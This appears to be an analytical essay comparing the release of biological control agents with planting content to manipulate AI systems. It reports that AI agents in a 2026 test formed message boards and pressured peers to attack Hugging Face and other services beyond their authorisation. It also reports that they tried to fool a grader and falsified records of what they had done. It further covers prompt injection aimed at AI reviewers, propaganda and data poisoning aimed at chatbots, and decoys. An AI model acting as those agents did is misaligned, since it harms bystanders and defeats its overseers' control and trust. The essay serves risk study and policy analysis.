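In 2005, the security researcher Dave Aitel proposed a more controlled kind of worm for closed company networks. It would spread slowly, and people would approve many of the steps. He called these worms "nematodes", after the roundworms used to control pests. Seltzer (2005) answered in *Kill Pests, Dont Spread Them* that a company with the authority to run such a worm could install ordinary management software instead. Weaver and Ellis add that a laptop could carry the worm out of its approved network and into someone else's.

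This argument is strong where the owner controls every machine, but weaker where nobody does, which is where people are most tempted to use a worm. There, the critics rely on the lack of consent and the uncertain outcome. eWeek's *Good Worms Not Mature* described the idea as worth serious technical study, but raised the question of who would be liable if the code behaved differently in the wild than in the laboratory. Anyone who lets a Cowpox-style cure spread to other people's AI agents would face the same question.

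### Spoofing and the flash crash

In spoofing, a trader places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them. A large false sell order makes it look as if the price is about to fall. Trading algorithms that read the order book, the list of waiting orders, may then lower their prices, and the spoofer buys cheaply. The second-order effects begin when other traders react to those algorithms.

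On May 6, 2010, the US Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them within the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. US regulators first attributed the "flash crash" mainly to one investment firm's very large automated sale in a nervous market. Five years later, the government also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from a house in London, of contributing to the crash. *Release Number 7156-15* from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, alleged that his spoofing program had run for over two hours just before the sharp drop, putting close to $200 million of pressure on the price of a major futures contract.

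The government was more cautious than the headlines about what caused the Flash Crash. The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, says that Sarao contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders and that this imbalance was one of the causes of the crash. A government expert made a similar statement, quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*.

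In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied the order book millisecond by millisecond. They found it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing could have caused the crash, or that the crash was a foreseeable result of it (Fortune, 2016). They considered the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

The dispute is hard to settle because no record of the orders can show what other traders would have done without Sarao's false ones. By early afternoon, there were more than twice as many sell orders as buy orders, and according to the complaint, Sarao's made up between 20% and 29% of the sell orders. If the ratio was exactly two to one, removing his orders would have lowered it to between 1.4 and 1.6 to one, so much of the imbalance would have remained. But this rough calculation leaves out the effect of any traders who added sell orders or withdrew buy orders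 because they believed his were real.

Sarao settled later that year, admitting that he contributed to the imbalance and agreeing to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). An admission in a settlement is weak evidence about how a market works. Sarao also admitted creating artificial prices on other days that had no flash crash, so spoofing alone was not enough to cause one. It may still have made the market more fragile on a day when something else triggered the crash. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) notes that nobody can fully reconstruct the events. If experts cannot agree on the cause with almost every order on record, tracing the effects of a planted web page will be even harder.

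### Traps for web crawlers

In January 2025, a programmer released Nepenthes, a tool that leads web crawlers into an endless maze of meaningless pages. Like Nightshade, it is meant to make unlicensed copying expensive. Soon afterwards, the developer of a similar tool, Iocaine, told the news site Ars Technica that it had cut bot traffic to his website by 94%. That is a large effect on the target, but the figure covers only one site and relies on its owner's count. The crawlers may also have collected more pages from other sites instead.

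The clearest side effects fall on the website that sets the trap. The documentation for Nepenthes warns that the tool adds to the server's load and that any site using it will probably disappear from search results, because the trap cannot tell a search engine's crawler from one that collects training data. Cloudflare tried to limit side effects when it launched its own maze in March 2025. It told search engines not to index the pages and filled them with accurate scientific text, so that a model trained on them would not learn falsehoods.

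People disagree about how much the traps affect AI models. Some people who set them hope to degrade the models, while OpenAI told Ars Technica that it designs its systems to withstand such efforts. The trap-setters' traffic counts can't settle this because they only cover activity on the website. The effect may be small, because the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the Anthropic experiment all taught the model the same thing, whereas random text teaches it nothing consistent and is fairly easy to filter out. A convincing test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the maze pages and one without.

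### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions told AI systems to review the papers favourably. One professor defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who have AI do their work when a conference forbids it.

In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Ye, Pang and colleagues tested manipulation of AI reviewers and found that it raised papers' scores considerably. In their simulation, manipulating 5% of reviews caused 12% of the papers that would have ranked in the top 30% to fall below that cutoff. Conferences accept a limited number of papers, so dishonest authors gain at the expense of honest ones.

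Janis Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) complicates this estimate. Simple hidden instructions raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%, but many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without manipulation. Hidden instructions can change few decisions by a reviewer that accepts nearly everything, although they may still raise a paper's score above its rivals'. The effect in practice also depends on how many reviewers use AI and how closely editors follow their recommendations, which neither study could measure.

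Conference organisers then adopted the method. The International Conference on Machine Learning hid instructions in the papers it sent out for its 2026 meeting to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. It rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers it caught, about 2% of all submissions. Some of those papers had co-authors who had broken no rule. The rejections are a second-order effect because they followed from AI systems obeying the hidden text. The earlier experiments measured scores and gave no indication that organisers would reject papers on this scale.

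### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages and have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which researches disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that its real audience was AI systems.

Researchers have reached very different estimates of how well this works.

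| Study (2025) | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Answers that repeated a false claim spread by the network | 33% |
| Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues | Answers that repeated disinformation | 5% |
| Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues | Answers that referred to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Answers that cited sources linked to the Russian state | 18% |

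Much of the difference in results comes from the questions asked. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Some of its prompts treated the claim as true, and others asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found that chatbots referred to Pravda sites mostly when answering narrow questions on topics that better sources had barely covered. They concluded that gaps in reliable information explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

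NewsGuard's figure is a reasonable guide to how chatbots handle the claims the network promotes most, and the 5% figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see. Neither figure measures the network's own effect, because the same claims also appear in Russian state media. These tests also do not show that the sites have changed what any model learned in training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a new page within hours.

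The network has also reached bystanders such as Wikipedia. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the company CheckFirst found nearly 2,000 links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles, across 44 languages. Developers train models on Wikipedia, so an editor who adds such a link, perhaps without knowing what the site is, gives the network's material a more respectable route into those models.

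### Agents that recruited one another

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered an improvised message board. These agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks.

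Some agents used messages to change what other agents did, although nobody had deliberately deployed a system to manipulate them. Hugging Face, a bystander, was harmed as a second-order effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent recognised that it should not harm a real company and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had received proper authorisation. Other agents pressed peers to try experiments that would probably ruin the peers' assigned tasks. One argued that its peer's score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds.

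The influence had limits. A few agents declined to take part, and others objected to particular tactics, such as emailing a data owner under false pretences.

The board's effect on the agents that found it is harder to determine. While the attack was growing, more than 90% of the 533 active agents quickly joined in. However, Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Agents with an impossible task had a reason both to look for the board and to join the attack.

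The timing is better evidence of influence. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that a first step into Hugging Face's systems worked, and agents dropped other projects to help. Their assigned tasks and training had not changed in those hours. But that agent's message gave the others both useful information and an example to follow, so the rise could have come from persuasion, opportunity or both. A researcher could separate the two by giving some agents only the information and others the same information with messages from eager peers.

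Agents in training runs had created an earlier message board in May, when they began leaving notes for one another. By July 4, their activity had overloaded an internal service. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service on July 6, erasing the notes as a side effect. By July 8, agents in the new tests had set up another board. The agent that started it did so to get help with an impossible exercise, and had not found a smaller board that other agents had started five hours earlier.

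Reinvention explains the boards' return more simply than selection does. The models, the impossible exercises and a shared service were all still there, and two boards appeared independently within hours. Anderson suggests that clearing such boards will favour the groups with the most persistent goals. That may happen in future, but selection needs something to survive the clearing, and here the messages were gone.

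The attack also reached beyond Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents got into an environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but they believed an automated grader would check how they had obtained them, and they hoped to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so a forecaster who knew exactly how the exercises were scored would have seen no reason for the attack.

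The investigators had six days on site and too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives.

### Exposure without consequences

Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, shows manipulation on a much larger scale. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) covers 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts over 17 days in January and February 2026. A language model sorted the posts, and a cybersecurity expert checked those it had marked as malicious.

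| Type of post | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Benign | 81.7% |
| Toxic, such as harassment | 3.7% |
| Manipulative, such as false authority or urgency | 12.9% |
| Malicious, such as scams or attempts to steal passwords | 1.5% |

The remaining 0.2% were harmful posts that the model did not categorize. The manipulative category is the least reliable, because the model may have counted harmless posts written in a dramatic style. The malicious posts appeared among ordinary discussions of trading and software, so an agent could come across them during routine work. An agent that read 50 random posts would have about an even chance of seeing at least one malicious post.

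The study counted malicious posts that agents could have read, but it did not measure how agents responded to them. The same number of posts may do trivial damage if one reader in ten thousand obeys them, or a thousand times more if one in ten does. It is also unclear how many of the accounts were AI agents acting by themselves, since people can post through them. 10a Labs cites one analysis which estimated that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. To measure consequences, researchers would need records from the computers running the agents, or would need to observe their own test agents as they read the site.

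### What forecasters had foreseen

Anderson argues that nobody should have been surprised by the general nature of the Hugging Face attack. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues had warned that groups of AI agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had. They correctly forecast the kind of event, but they gave no date and did not describe agents in a safety test attacking an outside company. The forecast is also less impressive because it was one item on a long list.

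In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues came closer to a forecast that could be scored against outcomes. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. If organisations carried on as before, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% on average, and from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

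The Hugging Face attack fits the first category, which includes harm from misaligned systems with skills in deception and hacking. But the study defined a catastrophe as roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the attack fell far short of that, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Their categories are also too broad to be informative about message boards or one agent recruiting another.

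The table gives a judgement of how these and other forecasts compare with events.

| Forecast | Event | Kind of event | Timing | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bontchev, on "good" viruses | Welchia, 2003 | Foreseen | No date | Loss of control foreseen, congestion at the Navy not |
| Ye and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden instructions in papers, 2025 | Foreseen | No date | Inflated scores foreseen, use by organisers not |
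| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Foreseen | No date | Not foreseen |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Covered by a broad category | Five-year window | Not foreseen |

On August 18, 2003, the day of the first reports of Welchia, Techdirt's *Do We Want A Good Version Of The Internet Worm?* (2003) summarised the usual objection to such worms, that they would inevitably have bad unintended consequences. The Navy's trouble became public within days. The forecast of harm was correct, but a Navy administrator could have done little with it because it did not specify what would fail.

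Details can be hard to guess even after the event. When Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, began work on the Hugging Face attack, its outline was already public. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she lists five things she had wrong at that point. She had expected a few agents rather than 1,200, and little real communication between them. She had assumed that they were trying to steal answers, but they were mostly trying to fool a grader. She had not expected them to sacrifice their own tasks for others, or to work so hard at falsifying the records of what they had done.

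Nobody could have predicted the July 2026 date from the published theory, but OpenAI's own records already contained warning signs in June. A team there had noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. Axios reports that an alert on June 27 led staff to discover agents using a message board to move through the network, and that the staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since extended to such tests would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

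## Deciding whether to release: testing, reversibility and precaution

In many of these cases, somebody foresaw the kind of trouble that followed but not the details. Anyone deciding whether to release an insect or plant a decoy therefore has to rely on a forecast that is probably wrong in places. Governments have formal rules for deciding whether to release an insect, but people who plant content to mislead AI systems have no comparable approval process.

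### How governments approve control organisms

The international standard is ISPM 3, *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2017), issued under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty with more than 180 parties. Under the standard, the importing country should analyse the risk before anyone releases a control organism, because the organism may itself be a pest. The importer lists the organism's confirmed hosts, its natural enemies and any known hazards to other species. Authorities may also want to know about conflicting interests over the target. Organisms collected in the wild should ideally spend at least one generation in quarantine, which helps to remove parasites that travelled with them.

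Some of these steps address failures in the case histories. A review of conflicting interests in the 1950s might have let someone speak up for the Caribbean's native cacti. The standard also recommends telling neighbouring countries about releases that may affect them. But it deals with the organism's natural enemies mainly by keeping them out of the shipment. Nobody asked which local animals might eat the gall flies, and an importer could still complete all the paperwork without asking this about another organism.

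Monitoring is the weakest part of the standard. Under the standard, authorities should keep records for tracing a released organism and have a plan for unexpected harm, but they only "may monitor" the organism's effects, so the plan is of little use if nobody is looking for the harm.

New Zealand has stricter rules. Its *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* prohibits anyone from releasing a new species without approval from the Environmental Protection Authority. Landcare Research's applications for weed control include a risk assessment, a cost-benefit analysis and evidence that it has consulted the people affected. The public then has 30 working days to comment before an independent committee decides.

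The Authority must refuse an organism that is likely to cause certain harms, whatever its benefits. These harms, listed in the Environment Guide's *Conditional Release*, include significant displacement of a native species, significant deterioration of natural habitats and significant harm to human health. If a serious harm is unlikely, the committee weighs it against the benefits instead. Second-order effects count too, because the Act defines an effect to include potential effects and those that build up over time or in combination with others.

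A full release ends most of the Act's control over an organism. The organism can then move around the country, subject only to restrictions in two other laws, and its species no longer counts as new. Under a conditional release, the Authority can require monitoring, limit the organism's spread and demand a contingency plan, and by default the approval lasts no more than five years. When the approval expires, the organism's users must destroy or export it unless they have a new approval. This is practical for a crop in a field, but hardly practical for a parasitoid wasp that has spread across a region.

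In the United States, the Department of Agriculture issues the permits. For weed control, specialists from several federal agencies advise it, reviewing the list of test plants and later the test results. The department also assesses environmental effects and consults the Fish and Wildlife Service about endangered species. In the tamarisk case, this consultation led to the 200-mile buffer that later failed.

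### Releasing the version that dies out first

ISPM 3 does not cover genetically modified organisms, for which researchers have proposed a more gradual approach. The hardest case is the gene drive, a genetic change passed to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring. It can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it, so a small release might suppress malaria mosquitoes over a large area. Noble and colleagues suggested in a 2018 modelling study that even an inefficient drive would probably spread from one population to others. If so, a field trial of a standard gene drive could not be kept small.

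Researchers therefore plan to start with versions that die out. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on modified mosquitoes describes a progression from the laboratory to confined trials, staged open releases and then long-term surveillance. Target Malaria, a research consortium, planned to release sterile males in Burkina Faso first, then fertile males that have mostly sons but carry no gene drive, and only then to consider mosquitoes with a gene drive. It released the sterile males in 2019 and the fertile males in August 2025, but the government suspended the project later that month. As of late 2025, nobody had released a gene-drive organism into the wild.

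The suspension shows the advantage of this order. Burkina Faso's government could still change its mind, because the modification would gradually disappear without further releases.

But a self-limiting trial ends too soon to reveal some effects. *Release of genetically engineered insects* (David, Kaser and colleagues, 2013) separates the effects that occur while an insect's numbers are changing from those that occur after its numbers have settled. A release of sterile insects, for example, briefly gives predators more to eat, but the effects of long-term scarcity appear only after the insect has been scarce for longer than a short trial lasts.

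The target can also adapt during a release. In Japan, wild female melon flies evolved to reject the sterile males that a control programme was releasing. The programme still eradicated the flies by changing the number of males it released. The managers of a self-spreading release would not be able to adjust the numbers in this way once it was under way.

A similar order would suit AI manipulation. A company could run a decoy for a week before making it permanent, or test false pages on a closed network before putting them on the open web. An expiry date alone gives less protection. The Welchia worm disrupted the Navy's network months before it was due to remove itself.

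### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a serious threat before they have proof of it. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. New Zealand's Act similarly requires officials to take into account the need for caution when an organism's effects are uncertain.

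The best argument for the weak form is that proof may come too late. On Moorea, conclusive evidence that the rosy wolfsnail would wipe out the native tree snails came only as the native snails were disappearing. The main weakness of this form is that it rules out little. Two officials could both consider the need for caution and still disagree about whether to approve a release.

A strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and activists, takes this position. Under the strictest version of the principle, nobody may release anything until they have shown that it is safe.

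One argument for this concerns irreversible disasters. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that people should not accept even a tiny risk of ruin if they will take it repeatedly. If each release has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, 1,000 independent releases have a 63% chance of causing at least one, even though each release could look worthwhile by itself. Another argument is that it seems fair to make the person who releases a decoy pay for the evidence, because that person gets most of the benefit while bystanders bear much of the risk.

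The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because inaction also carries risks. If people must avoid every option that might cause serious harm, they may have no options left. He thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

The gumwood tree shows how serious the risks of inaction can be. It grows wild only on the island of St Helena, and in the early 1990s a foreign scale insect was killing it. Biologists released a ladybird that feeds on the insect, and the trees recovered. If the biologists had first had to prove that the release was completely safe, the island could have lost its gumwoods.

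Regulators are more likely to hear about a harmful release than about a good one they refused. When they reject a safe insect proposed for weed control, the weed keeps spreading and few people connect the spread with the decision. This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. Today they would probably refuse the five insects described in *Successes We May Not Have Had*, all of which controlled weeds in the United States.

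Sunstein still accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a more precise account, based on the work of John Rawls. He argued that people should avoid the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they would gain by taking the risk, and could face an unacceptable result if they took it. A company that fills the open web with false pages to save a little bandwidth might meet these conditions. The biologists on St Helena did not, because refusing the release could also have ended in disaster.

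### What a test or an early stop is worth

Suppose a release gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

On average it does harm, although nine out of ten such releases turn out well.

Now suppose there is a test that stops 80% of harmful releases and 30% of harmless ones. The expected value becomes

0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = +2.3.

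The false alarms cost 2.7, but the test prevents an expected loss of 16, so it is well worth using.

If there is no test, but somebody can stop the release early and limit the loss to 30, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6.

In this example, being able to stop early is worth more than a fairly good test. Using both gives +5.7, slightly less than early stopping alone. When early stopping reduces the loss to 30, the test prevents an expected loss of only 2.4, which is less than the expected benefit lost to its false alarms.

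These figures assume that early stopping always works. If the full loss of 200 occurs whenever it fails, early stopping has to work about 78% of the time to be as good as the test. That is demanding, because somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the release and still be able to do something about it. With the gall flies, it took about two decades just to notice the harm.

The best choice also depends on how likely harm is.

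| Chance of harm | Release with no safeguards | Test first | Stop early | Test first and stop early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +7.9 | +6.5 | +9.6 | +6.9 |
| 10% | −11.0 | +2.3 | +6.0 | +5.7 |
| 30% | −53.0 | −7.1 | −2.0 | +3.1 |

### When nobody knows the probabilities

In the example, a release with no safeguards breaks even when the chance of harm is 4.8%. The record of weed control shows how hard it can be to tell whether the actual chance is above or below that figure. The true rate of serious harm in that record could be 0.8% or 8%, depending on how much goes unnoticed. The release in the example would be worth +8.3 at the lower rate and −6.8 at the higher.

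AI decoys lack even this kind of record. Researchers could create one by running trials. About 62 independent trials with no serious harm would give 95% confidence that the risk per trial was below 4.8%, and a laboratory could run that many in a day. But the trials would miss any harm that occurs outside the laboratory.

The gains and losses, including the loss from doing nothing, may be as uncertain as the probabilities. The example assumes that doing nothing loses nothing. If it lost 15, even the unprotected release would be better, with an expected value of −11.

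One response is to ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original example, this means never releasing anything, even if the chance of harm is one in a million. Another response is to guess a probability and calculate as before, but a bad guess can then lead to the wrong decision.

It is more useful to ask how wrong the estimated chance of harm can be before the decision changes. With a test and an early stop, the release has a positive expected value if the chance of harm is below about 54%, compared with 4.8% with neither. At a 10% risk, adding the test to an early stop lowers the expected value by 0.3, a small loss in exchange for protection against a badly mistaken estimate. This still requires some idea of how well the safeguards work, but people can measure that more easily than they can predict every possible harm.

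### Where AI is easier to test, and where it is harder

Researchers have not tested how well rules for control organisms would work for AI, so the comparison below is an inference from the evidence in both fields.

| Property | Control organism | AI manipulation | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Host range usually stays stable for years | Depends on the target's model, instructions and software | Harder, because any update can change the result |
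| Self-spread | Breeds and moves by itself | Most decoys stay put, but some text and images pass between AI agents | Easier for decoys that stay put |
| Speed of adaptation | Usually years or longer | Can take minutes if an operator changes the instructions | Harder, because results go out of date quickly |
| Reversibility | Very low once the species is established | The owner can delete a page, but not what others have learned from it | Easier at first, then harder |
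| Repeatable trials | No two sites or seasons are the same | Researchers can restart the same system many times | Much easier |
| Inspection | Researchers can observe and dissect the organism | Researchers can read messages and reasoning, if they have access | Easier for their own systems, harder for an attacker's |
| Near-identical copies | Individuals usually vary | Thousands of AI agents may run on one model | One test covers more systems, but so does one failure |

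Deleting planted content, such as a defender's decoy, may not undo its effects. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident in a public experiment called the AI Village, in which OpenAI's model o3 made up a list of 93 contacts while four AI agents were organising an event. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Nobody had planted this falsehood, but a planted one could persist in the same way.

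Different models can make the same errors, as copies of one model do. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A decoy that misleads one harmless assistant may therefore also mislead others that run on different models.

Several practices from biological control apply well here. The most important is to define harm in advance. Devos and colleagues recommend specifying what needs protection, where and for how long, and how much damage is tolerable. Risk assessors then write out each chain of events that could lead to the harm and look for a step they can show is very unlikely. If they find one, they need not study the rest of that chain.

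A decoy that plants a false password could harm a bystander if the intruder believes the password, the intruder's operator passes it on, and somebody uses it to break into a real system. The designer cannot predict what the operator will do, but can prevent such a break-in by making sure that the password does not work anywhere. The decoy could still cause harm in other ways, for example if the operator switches to a better attack tool.

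Researchers can also quarantine a decoy by testing it on a closed copy of a network. Defenders could keep trace-back records, such as a private register of their false passwords and documents, to help a confused bystander identify one later. Host-range results would go out of date quickly, so approval for a decoy would need to expire far sooner than New Zealand's five years, and probably whenever a major new model came into use.

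### What current AI guidance covers

In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, sort groups of AI agents by who is in charge. In the simplest case, one organisation controls every agent. In the next, several organisations share a set of rules. In the most difficult case, agents meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

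Much of their advice resembles the rules for control organisms. They recommend testing the whole group instead of each agent separately, starting in a closed environment with few agents and a limited range of actions. Testers make the conditions more realistic as they gain confidence. Testers should also introduce faults, such as a corrupted message or a missing agent, to see whether the group contains the damage or makes it worse. They should run each test more than once, because the same starting conditions can produce different results.

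Reid and colleagues also want people to be able to stop and undo what agents do. During long tasks, the operator can save the system's state at intervals and restore an earlier state if something goes wrong. Circuit breakers can slow or halt agents that act too often or use too many resources. If an agent starts other agents, shutting it down should shut them down too.

These safeguards work best inside one organisation. Once an agent has made a binding deal with another company or sent it data, its owner can reverse this only with the other company's cooperation or through a contract or the courts, which takes far longer than the original action. On the open internet, no operator can halt a failure that is spreading across several platforms. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

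They also warn that tests go out of date because the agents change the environment they work in. A booking agent might pass a test alongside a handful of others and then have to compete with dozens six months later. Tests of decoys also go out of date once attackers have encountered the decoys.

The report by Reid and colleagues offers little to someone who wants to interfere with another organisation's AI agents. It treats planted instructions and false identities as attacks, and advises on how to keep them out or limit the damage. It contains no procedure for deciding whether to plant misleading content, which systems to test it on or whom to warn. For the safety of individual agents, it refers readers to guidance from Singapore's government, Australia's cyber agency and its Five Eyes intelligence partners, and the security organisation OWASP. That guidance is also mainly for organisations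 that want to use AI agents safely.

A company could follow all the advice on protecting its own agents and still release a decoy that harms someone else's.

### The case for acting without waiting

Defenders under attack have a strong argument against a long approval process. While they wait, an intruder can steal data or damage systems, and attackers can adapt without seeking approval. A decoy on the defender's own network also reaches few bystanders, and the defender can switch it off. The intruder it deceives seems to have no claim to accurate information.

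This argument is strongest for decoys that only waste an intruder's time, and weaker for the version of Mantis that breaks into the computer the operator is using, which may belong to another victim. US law generally forbids breaking into someone else's computer, even in response to an attack. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed limited countermeasures, but neither became law.

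The argument also mostly leaves out second-order effects. If decoys lead criminals to adopt better tools, the defender who set the first decoy may still benefit overall, while companies without decoys face stronger attacks. Individual defenders have little reason to consider this harm to others.

Once a country has imported a control organism, ISPM 3 allows it to exempt later imports of the same species from some or all of the requirements, and to publish lists of approved and prohibited organisms. A possible compromise for decoys is to test each type once and then let any defender use it on their own network without applying again. Designs that spread, or that act on other people's computers, would still need individual review. A list of approved decoys would have to change often to keep up with new models, and publishing it would help attackers recognise the decoys. Reviewers might therefore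 have to approve general designs and leave defenders to vary the details.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose interference on a much larger scale. They argue that states could deter one another from racing to build overwhelmingly powerful AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The measures range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. Covert sabotage could include a state poisoning a rival's training data.

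Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a version of Sunstein's point about inaction. If one state gained decisive power through AI, or lost control of its AI, the result could be catastrophic for everybody else. They think threatened states would resort to sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threat of sabotage explicit and stable. They suggest that states agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. If deterrence worked, no state would have to carry out the sabotage.

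Critics doubt that this form of deterrence would be so stable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2025, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warned about escalation. A state whose power stations or data centres come under attack may not know whether the attacker intends to stop there. It might retaliate, or hide its projects so well that rivals assume the worst. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out the same year that progress in AI is hard to observe from outside. A state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence does not need perfect information and that the alternatives are worse.

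Both sides have little evidence, because no state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's advanced AI project. But by the standards biologists apply to a release, covert poisoning would be one of the hardest forms of sabotage to justify. The saboteur could not test it on the real target or reliably undo it after training. If the rival put the finished model to use without noticing the damage, hospitals and businesses could come to depend on it, and the saboteur could not warn them without revealing what it had done.
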